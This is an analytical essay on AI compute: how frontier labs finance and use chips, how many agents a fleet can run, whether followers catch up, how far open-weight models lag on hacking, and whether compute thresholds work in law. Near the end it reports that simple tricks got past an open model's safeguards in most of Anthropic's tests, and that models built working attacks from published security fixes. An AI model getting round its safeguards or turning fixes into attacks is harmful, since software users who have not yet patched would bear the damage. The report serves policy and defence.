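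These suppliers guarantee loans rather than make them, so investors need less confidence in Anthropic. The largest group of guaranteed loans pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The difference of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of the guarantee, because the lenders without one are also repaid last. The guarantee is therefore worth at most $660 million a year on the $24 billion of debt at the lower rate.

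So suppliers' support made borrowing cheaper and easier, but some investors accepted the risk without it. Anthropic was much smaller then, with annualised revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced the project in November 2025. Even these lenders were betting that Anthropic could pay rent for five years, which they could do without an opinion on scaling laws. If it couldn't pay, they would have a claim on the chips.

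### How binding are the promises?

A company that can cancel an order risks much less than the headline price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) adds up the payments under Anthropic's original lease with SpaceX, which are $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. But once either side can leave with 90 days' notice, Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

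Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, about 24%, either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals or include a right to terminate. Much of the rest is firmer. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes many payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Accepting that mismatch is better evidence of Anthropic's confidence than announcing many gigawatts of capacity.

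Developers' reactions to better algorithms could also show why they want chips. A company that needed chips only for a fixed amount of customer work would order fewer after halving the compute used for each answer, while one that expected high returns from research would keep its order and run more experiments. So far companies have mostly ordered more. The four big spenders' forecasts of their 2026 spending rose from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October, even as models became more efficient. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald notes that this was because of late deliveries.

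Rising demand could explain those forecasts just as well. A clearer test would be a period when a company's algorithms improved quickly but its sales stopped growing. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue still rose about 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz.

### Could they all be wrong?

Developers can make mistakes even when they have private evidence. OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size was wrong, and in the spring of 2026 several developers feared that they had bought too little compute.

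Agreement among developers is also weaker evidence than it looks. They hire from one another, read the same research and watch one another's spending, so their decisions to build at the same time are not independent tests of whether compute is worth the money. A company may even take a rival's large order as a sign that the rival knows something it doesn't.

Contract terms and spending splits show only what companies believe, and the companies could all be making the same mistake. Measured returns from models trained with more compute are better evidence. These returns remained positive in 2026, but they don't show whether future returns will be large enough to repay commitments that run to 2045.

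### Owning chips and leading in AI

The companies with the best models neither own nor use most of the chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five best-resourced frontier developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
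| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but data centres need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18%, which is within Epoch AI's May estimate of 15 to 20%. Epoch AI also concluded in May that the five probably used less than half of the total. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five used about 51% by the newer estimates.

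The remaining chips ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems for recommending content, generating images, studying biology and controlling robots. Better algorithms for language models can therefore lead companies to run these models on chips taken from other uses as well as on newly made chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost three times what OpenAI used. But its AI lab probably had less than half of them, because Google also rents chips to customers and uses them for its other products. Meta also owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but had weaker models.

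Owning chips still matters when contracts end or chips are scarce, because the owner can decide whom to supply. But a model's quality depends on how much compute its developers can use, and ranking companies or countries by the chips they own can give a badly wrong estimate of that amount.

### Why fourfold growth can't last

OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can add computing power only as fast as the industry makes new chips.

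The industry would then have to quadruple its own output every year. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, spending has to grow by a factor of 4 / 1.3, or about 3.1, each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, not far below the current annual output of the American economy. Epoch AI claims only that spending would have to more than double each year. Exact doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030 and $32 trillion in 2032. Neither path is possible unless AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

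Sites with large power connections, permits and equipment are harder to find than money, so money is probably not the first limit on expansion. Epoch AI thinks lenders will keep financing expansion in the near term, and Broadcom and two investment firms want to use similar loans for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

Construction plans also suggest that individual sites will grow more slowly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would rise about sixfold in the next 18 months. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts of power capacity in 2028, only 2.4 times as much as Colossus 2 has now. For the record to stay on trend, Fairwater's chips would have to do about two and a half times as much work per watt as those at Colossus 2.

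### What a slowdown would do to the leaders

Progress would continue if growth slowed. Epoch AI points out that even constant spending adds to the stock of chips for years, that chips keep improving, and that companies can develop new models with the compute they have.

If the slowdown affected everyone equally, the leaders would keep their advantage. By the earlier formula for followers' lag, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute is 7.5 months behind if compute grows fourfold and software improves tenfold a year, or 11 months behind if software improves only threefold a year. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, those lags would rise to about 10 and 18 months. They would rise further if having fewer chips for experiments slowed software progress.

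Followers would start to catch up if the leaders' compute growth slowed first. A small developer can quadruple its compute without using much of the world's supply, whereas a company that already uses a third of all AI chips can't quadruple its share. If the leader's compute grew 1.5-fold a year and the follower's grew fourfold, a tenfold gap would close in about two years and four months. Chinese companies would find fourfold growth difficult under strict export controls, but a well-funded American company might manage it.

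A general slowdown would also make it harder for a newcomer to reach the front by buying computing power. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was new at the end of the year, and a rich company could assemble a competitive share from one year's production. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold in a year, one-third would be new. Companies that had bought or leased chips earlier would hold the rest, and a newcomer would have to persuade them to give some up.

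## If everyone had the same model, would compute still matter?

A newcomer that can't get enough chips to train a leading model can still download one. The best open-weight models of 2026 were only months behind the best closed ones, so a world where everyone has the same model is easy to imagine. In that world, no developer would gain anything from better training, and compute would matter only for running the model.

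An owner can use extra inference compute to run more copies of the model, each on its own task, or to let the model reason for longer or try several times on each task. The essay *counting agis* explains why the number of copies matters. If human-level AI were so expensive that only a few copies could run, the world would hardly change at first. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

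### How many agents can a chip run?

Since writing a token takes about two operations for each of a model's N active parameters, a chip that performs F useful operations a second can run this many agents that each write v tokens a second:

agents per chip = F / (2 · N · v)

A model with 100 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3, needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A chip that delivers 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second would therefore produce 1,000 tokens a second, enough for 20 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. The assumed chip speed is about a tenth of the H100's official speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion operations a second.

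| Chips | Agents running at once | Equivalent in full-time employees' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 168,000 |
| 1.7 million | 34 million | 143 million |

The last column assumes that agents run day and night and employees work 40 hours a week. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, while OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. With the same model, OpenAI's chips could run about 850 times as many agents as the V3 cluster, though in practice both companies would need some of their chips for other work. The gap between countries is smaller. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

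The calculation counts only arithmetic, but memory often limits a chip first. Before the model can write a token, the chip must read the parameters and the agent's cache of earlier text from memory. In Epoch AI's example, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 reads 500 gigabytes of parameters at each step, whether it is serving 100 agents or 800. Serving more agents at once therefore reduces the parameter reading per agent, but each agent adds its own cache, which grows as its work gets longer. The calculation also leaves out the text that agents read, which is usually much longer than the text they write.

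Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a more realistic test. It replays real coding sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and adds agents until the system becomes too slow for users. The average request contains about 27,000 tokens of input. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, could serve 57.5 agents, compared with 1.4 for each older H200. The H200 figure is about one-fourteenth of the 20 agents in the calculation, even though V4-Pro has only half as many active parameters as the model in the calculation. Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself, so the test probably exaggerates the difference between the two chips.

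These errors cancel out if both owners have the same kind of chip, and the larger fleet is still 850 times the size of the smaller one. But the count can be badly misleading if their chips differ. At the measured rates, 2,000 GB300s would run 115,000 agents, as many as 82,000 H200s would. H100-equivalents leave out much of this difference because they measure only arithmetic speed.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li uses this index and chip sales data to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Computing power measured by 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

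### Finding work for the agents

A compute owner gains less from each additional agent once the most valuable tasks are taken. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that if all the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 ran agents using the most capable models, they would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the paper estimates, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once.

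There may not be enough paying customers for so much work. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of those chips served customers at current prices, they would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold annually. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will have to fall or some agents will go unused. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* leaves open how much an owner would earn by using extra inference compute on more tasks, but predicts that the amount will vary by field. For example, a company's customers ask a limited number of support questions, but its programmers can always look for more faults in its software.

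Agents also need supervision. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people, but that the quality of their work varies. If each agent finished one piece of work a day and a person needed six minutes to check it, one supervisor could check 80 pieces in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 40,000 agents would need 500 supervisors and 34 million would need 425,000. Other agents could do some of the checking, but this would take more compute, and they might make the same mistakes because they run the same model.

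Some work requires things that chips can't provide. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (February 2026) observed that agents could do a lot online but little in the physical world. A million agents could propose a million chemistry experiments in an afternoon, but a laboratory with ten benches would need years to run them. Even online, an agent needs accounts, permissions and people willing to deal with it.

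### More effort on each task

A large owner that runs out of separate tasks can put more compute into each one. When a model makes many attempts and a checker picks out any correct answer, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the usual relationship as

ln(share of tasks solved) = −a · k^(−b)

where k is the number of attempts per task, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the tasks. The table uses a = 2 and b = 0.5 for illustration.

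| Attempts per task | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The first tenfold increase in attempts adds about 40 percentage points, and the last adds 4. Easy tasks need only a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to tasks the model can hardly do. The last 4 points cut the number of failures by two-thirds. How much that matters depends on how serious a failure is, so it would matter a great deal to a company designing aircraft but very little to one writing advertisements. An advertiser would also have no reliable way to choose the best of 10,000 drafts.

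Longer reasoning has limits too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites research that finds sharply diminishing returns when models use more inference compute to attempt tasks that take people longer.

The larger owner can take on more problems and also make more attempts at each. With 34 million agents, it could make 1,000 simultaneous attempts at each of 34,000 problems, while the smaller owner could make that many attempts at each of only 40. If the smaller owner instead made one attempt at each of the 34,000 problems, it would solve 14% of them by the illustrative formula, compared with the larger owner's 94%. To an outsider, the larger owner would seem to have a much better model.

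### When agents do AI research

Of all the uses of a large fleet, research could increase its owner's lead the most. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. On a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person 27 hours.

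AI developers already use agents heavily in their own work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A year at that rate would multiply usage about 4,000-fold, so the trend can't last long. Usage also doesn't show how much agents speed up research, since researchers may use them for work they would otherwise have skipped.

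Agents that do AI research need chips for experiments as well as chips to run on. Suppose each owner in the earlier calculation uses half its chips for agents and half for experiments, and a useful experiment takes 100 chips for a week. The smaller owner can then run 20,000 agents but only ten experiments at a time, while the larger one can run 17 million agents and 8,500 experiments. Both have 2,000 agents per experiment, probably far more than they need to plan it. They would do better to run fewer agents and more experiments, but the larger owner could still test 850 times as many ideas.

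The two owners' models would therefore probably not stay equal. If the owner with the larger fleet found a better training method and kept it secret, it would soon have a better model too. Running 850 times as many experiments wouldn't make progress 850 times as fast, though, because many would duplicate one another or test less promising ideas.

### Capability that comes from outside the model

Owners of the same model could also differ in what they build around it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI capability depends less and less on the base model. Most of them work at Google DeepMind and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They divide what they call non-model gains into three main kinds:

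- Inference gains come from using more compute when the model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems gains come from tools, instructions and ways of organising several agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.
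- Asset gains come from things that few people have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's expertise.

Only inference gains depend mainly on the number of chips. Building a good system takes expertise and some compute for testing, but a small team can do it, and anyone can copy the design once it is public. Asset gains could favour a government that has few chips but valuable secrets. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would have, but they say gains from restricted assets are very hard to estimate.

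One objection is that the base model still limits what any system can do. Many of the best-known examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that complex systems may gain more from a better model. They reply that more people can gain dangerous capabilities as the models available to everyone improve, even if the best results still require the best model. Non-model gains are therefore better evidence that dangerous abilities will spread than that the leaders will lose their advantage, since the leaders can use the same tools with better models and more chips.

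### Harm that takes only a few copies

Some harmful acts need so little compute that owning a large fleet of chips gives hardly any advantage in committing them. Epoch AI reports that in a controlled test, Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. That would rent one H100 chip for about three weeks at $2 an hour. A criminal who owns no chips could afford many such attacks, as could the owner of 2,000 chips.

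Goemans and colleagues consider whether cloud companies could detect misuse by looking for unusual surges in inference. They doubt that misuse would always need enough compute to stand out, and a $1,000 job would be a tiny part of a large cloud company's business.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* distinguishes harms that need only a certain level of ability from those that grow with the number of targets, the speed of the attack or the attacker's ability to adapt to active defenders. A novice seeking help with a biological weapon needs one good set of answers, so a second copy of the model adds little. Someone who wants to attack thousands of companies before they can respond would benefit from thousands of agents.

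Defenders with many chips can search their own software for flaws before attackers do, but the fixes have to reach users. GLM-5.3 built its attacks from security fixes that Firefox users had not yet received. More chips might have helped the defenders find the flaws and write the fixes sooner, but wouldn't have made users install the fixes faster.

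## Does compute decide what AI can do, or only who gets there first?

Someone who wants to break into unpatched browsers needs a model that is good enough to do it, not the best one available. That person cares about absolute capability, meaning whether an actor can do a particular thing at all. A company competing for customers cares more about its relative lead, meaning how far ahead of its rivals it is.

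### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that training a model to a given capability costs less over time, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget trains a more capable model over time, which also helps the actors who already spend the most. Together, better algorithms and cheaper chips cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

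The paper considers how three actors with different budgets reach an unspecified "Capability X". Suppose that training a model with X would cost $1 billion today and that the cost falls tenfold a year. A large company spends $100 million on each training run, a smaller company $10 million and a research group $1 million.

| Years from now | Cost of training X | Who can afford it | What the large company's run would cost today |
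|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | nobody | $100 million |
| 1 | $100 million | the large company | $1 billion |
| 2 | $10 million | both companies | $10 billion |
| 3 | $1 million | all three | $100 billion |

The research group gets X two years after the large company. By then, the large company can train a model that would cost $100 billion with today's chips and methods. Having less money delays the research group but doesn't stop it from getting X, and the group never catches up with the large company.

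This version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everybody gets each improvement immediately, and that nobody can use anyone else's model. Pilz and colleagues drop these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some methods secret, which widens their lead. Publishing a model's parameters narrows it, because the research group can have X as soon as the large company releases the model. The group would still need chips to run the model, but perhaps not many. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

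A lead is also worth more in some fields than in others. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program has almost no advantage. But in financial trading, a program slightly faster than its competitors can take most of the profit.

### The case that small developers catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually fade, even if they keep increasing their spending. They imagine two developers who each spend $1,000 on a training run in 2017. One, the "meek" developer, never spends more. The other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8, so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the other.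 By the scaling law, the gap in loss after t years is

gap = A · (3.9^t · C₀)^(−α) − A · (14^t · C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start and α is 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero as t grows, so the difference between them must eventually shrink too. With the paper's values, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the twentieth year, the big spender would be paying about $113 trillion for a training run, roughly the world's annual economic output, for a barely measurable improvement in loss.

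The evidence for this was thin in 2025. The best model priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the top overall score on a knowledge test. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by number of parameters, the small ones seemed to be as far behind as before or falling further behind.

The argument also treats AI as imitating a fixed body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. Reinforcement learning can teach a model things that no human has written down, and the paper leaves open whether its conclusion holds there. It also leaves open whether the conclusion holds in direct competition, where a tiny difference in skill can decide who wins.

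### Why the answer depends on the measure

The sequel, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, appeared in July 2026 and qualifies the first paper's conclusion. It lets P(C) stand for any measure of performance that never falls as effective compute C rises. Two developers start level, but one's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the other's by a larger factor b. The question is whether the gap between them,

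P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀)

shrinks to zero over time.

If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always vanishes, because both developers' scores rise towards the same limit. Any benchmark with a top score of 100% has such a limit.

If the measure has no upper limit, the gap vanishes only if P grows more slowly than log log C (the paper also requires the growth to be reasonably regular). After many years, the logarithms of the two developers' compute are close to t · log b and t · log a. One is a fixed multiple of the other, so taking the logarithm again gives a fixed difference. If a measure rises exactly in line with log log C, the gap therefore settles at a constant. Very few useful measures grow more slowly than that. Going from 10^20 to 10^26 operations raises log C from 20 to 26 but log log C only from 1.30 to 1.41. The capability scores behind the ECI rise roughly in line with log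 C, so on such a scale the gap would keep growing.

The choice of measure matters even if the leader's compute grows no faster than the follower's. Suppose that the leader always has ten times the follower's effective compute, and that the chance of an error at each step of a task is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is effective compute. Halving the error rate then takes about 90 times the compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.7, so when the follower makes errors on 10% of steps, the leader makes them on 7%. Once both have about three million times as much effective compute, the follower's error rate is 1% and the leader's is 0.7%. The table assumes that a single error makes the whole task fail and that errors are independent.

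| Errors per step (follower, leader) | Gap | Success on a 100-step task | Steps completed with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 7% | 3 points | 0.003%, 0.07% | 7, 10 |
| 1%, 0.7% | 0.3 points | 37%, 50% | 69, 99 |
| 0.1%, 0.07% | 0.03 points | 90%, 93% | 693, 990 |

The leader's advantage in errors per step shrinks a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while its advantage in the length of task it can handle grows from 3 steps to almost 300. On the 100-step task, its advantage is tiny at first, rises to 13 percentage points, and then shrinks as both developers approach 100%.

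*Two AI Metrics Diverged* finds the same pattern when it extends METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It assumes that this length doubles every seven months at the frontier, which is slower than the recent pace. A developer who kept spending what GPT-4 cost would progress at about 55% of that speed, doubling its task length about every 13 months. Its gap with the frontier in task length would grow indefinitely, but the gap in success on one-hour tasks would widen for some years and then close.

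Which measure matters depends on what the user needs. In the paper's example, one programmer checks an AI system's code after every few hours' worth of work and wants fewer mistakes in each piece. Eventually a cheap model makes so few that a better one is hardly worth paying for. Another programmer wants to hand over longer and longer jobs, and always benefits from a better model. Chess shows both situations. Any cheap phone can beat the world champion, so extra compute no longer helps against people, but it can still help one chess program beat another. When a government gives a contract only to the best model, even a tiny lead is enough to win it.

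The two papers suggest that export controls can preserve a lasting lead where better performance is always useful, but can only delay a rival where a fixed level is enough, as it is for many dangerous capabilities. The mathematics does not determine how soon a gap will close, and the gap can widen for years first.

### How long the delay is in hacking

Researchers have measured this delay most carefully in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

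The first part of the test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

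In the second part, the models attacked simulated company networks. The main network had about 20 machines, and a complete attack on it took 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was released.

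Followers were therefore further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks, which is consistent with the error-rate example. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it used only a few networks and couldn't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. The networks also had no defenders.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token attack |
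|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $1.19 |

At the developers' advertised prices, short tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents each with V4-Pro. An attacker who could wait five months would have paid about a fortieth as much for such a task.

Overall, UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two ranges overlap, and the newer one is based on two models, so the change could be smaller than it looks. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, lagged by six to seven months. They used a version of the ECI that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn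 a flaw into a working attack. On general capability, open-weight models were about four months behind in the first half of the year.

The most recent comparison, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new networks with stronger defences. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, so the lag was about four or five months. That lag has stayed much the same in 2026. But closed models improved sharply in the spring, so the models that anyone can download now have far more dangerous abilities than those available a year ago.

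### What defenders can do with a few months

A lead of several months can be valuable if the leader uses it to protect others. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release but gave selected defenders access. According to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 gave the public a similar ability about five months later. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

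Zhipu also gave defenders some warning. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to hold back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. The partners could find some flaws in that time, but fixes often take longer than two weeks to reach everyone who needs them.

A head start protects only the people whose software is fixed before attackers catch up. Suppose a dangerous ability becomes public after 150 days, and defenders take 60 days to find a flaw and write the fix. A browser that updates itself within 30 days of the fix is safe with 60 days to spare. A hospital that needs a year to update its equipment is exposed for about nine months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, one critic of open releases similarly says that a ransomware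 gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

Fixes can also help attackers, because they show where the flaw was. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) says Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. That precaution is less effective when a model can work out the flaw from the fix. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed with GLM-5.3 that people can now turn fixes into attacks using a model they have downloaded.

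A lead is therefore most useful for clearing a backlog of old flaws before attackers have a comparable model. After that, every published fix starts a race between attackers and the people who have to install it. Even so, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that software makers used to settle for making attacks expensive, but defenders now have a chance to win decisively. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web.

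Biology offers fewer such opportunities, because the human body can't be patched like software. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. During the delay, governments could restrict laboratory equipment and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Those measures would keep working after the model became public. But governments need to know when the delay has started, so the leader must test for the danger and tell them what it finds.

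### Laws that count operations

Several governments have used training compute to decide which AI models to oversee. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk.

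Hooker called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in 2024. She wrote that no government had justified its choice of number and that researchers were poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Developers could also improve a model in ways that don't count as training, such as letting it reason for longer. She proposed a threshold that moves automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk.

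Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute works well as a first filter. They acknowledge that it is a crude guide, because compute only roughly predicts loss, which only roughly predicts capability, which only roughly predicts risk. But a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. A high threshold also exempts universities and start-ups. Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they are expensive, easier to cheat on, and impossible to run before the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to choose which models to examine, then choose safeguards based on the results.

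That is a good defence of the principle, but efficiency gains have since made the filter much less accurate. GPT-4 took at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, which is above the European threshold. The July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 28 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, but its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. The European count also includes post-training and generating synthetic data, but these would have to take three times as much compute as pre-training for V4-Flash to reach the threshold.

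Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because post-training usually took about 1% as much. Reasoning models have made that advice out of date. In 2025, Epoch AI and policy researchers from Google DeepMind warned that updating the numbers probably won't be enough, because nobody knows how much capability each newer use of compute adds.

Lowering the threshold causes another problem. The European law took effect in August 2024, 28 months ago. If software has improved three- to tenfold a year since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP now achieves what would have taken 13 to 215 times as much compute when the law took effect. To cover models of the same ability, the threshold would have to fall to between 8 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, runs of those sizes cost about $1.1 million and $65,000, so the law would cover many start-ups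 and university departments. Heim and Koessler anticipated that efficiency would be a reason both to lower a threshold, because dangerous models need less compute, and to raise it, because otherwise more and more small developers have to comply.

Which way a compute threshold should move depends on what the law is for. A government that wants to watch the leaders, who usually reach new capabilities first, can let the threshold rise with the largest training runs. But this is less reliable now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI suggests, as one alternative, regulating companies rather than individual models. A government that wants to find every model with a particular dangerous ability has to test for that ability, because any fixed compute threshold will soon be too high.

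Testing doesn't settle what to do about a model that anyone can download. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web reported that it did not cover open ones as of August 2026. Thresholds on training compute place duties on developers, but a criminal can download a finished model without training anything.
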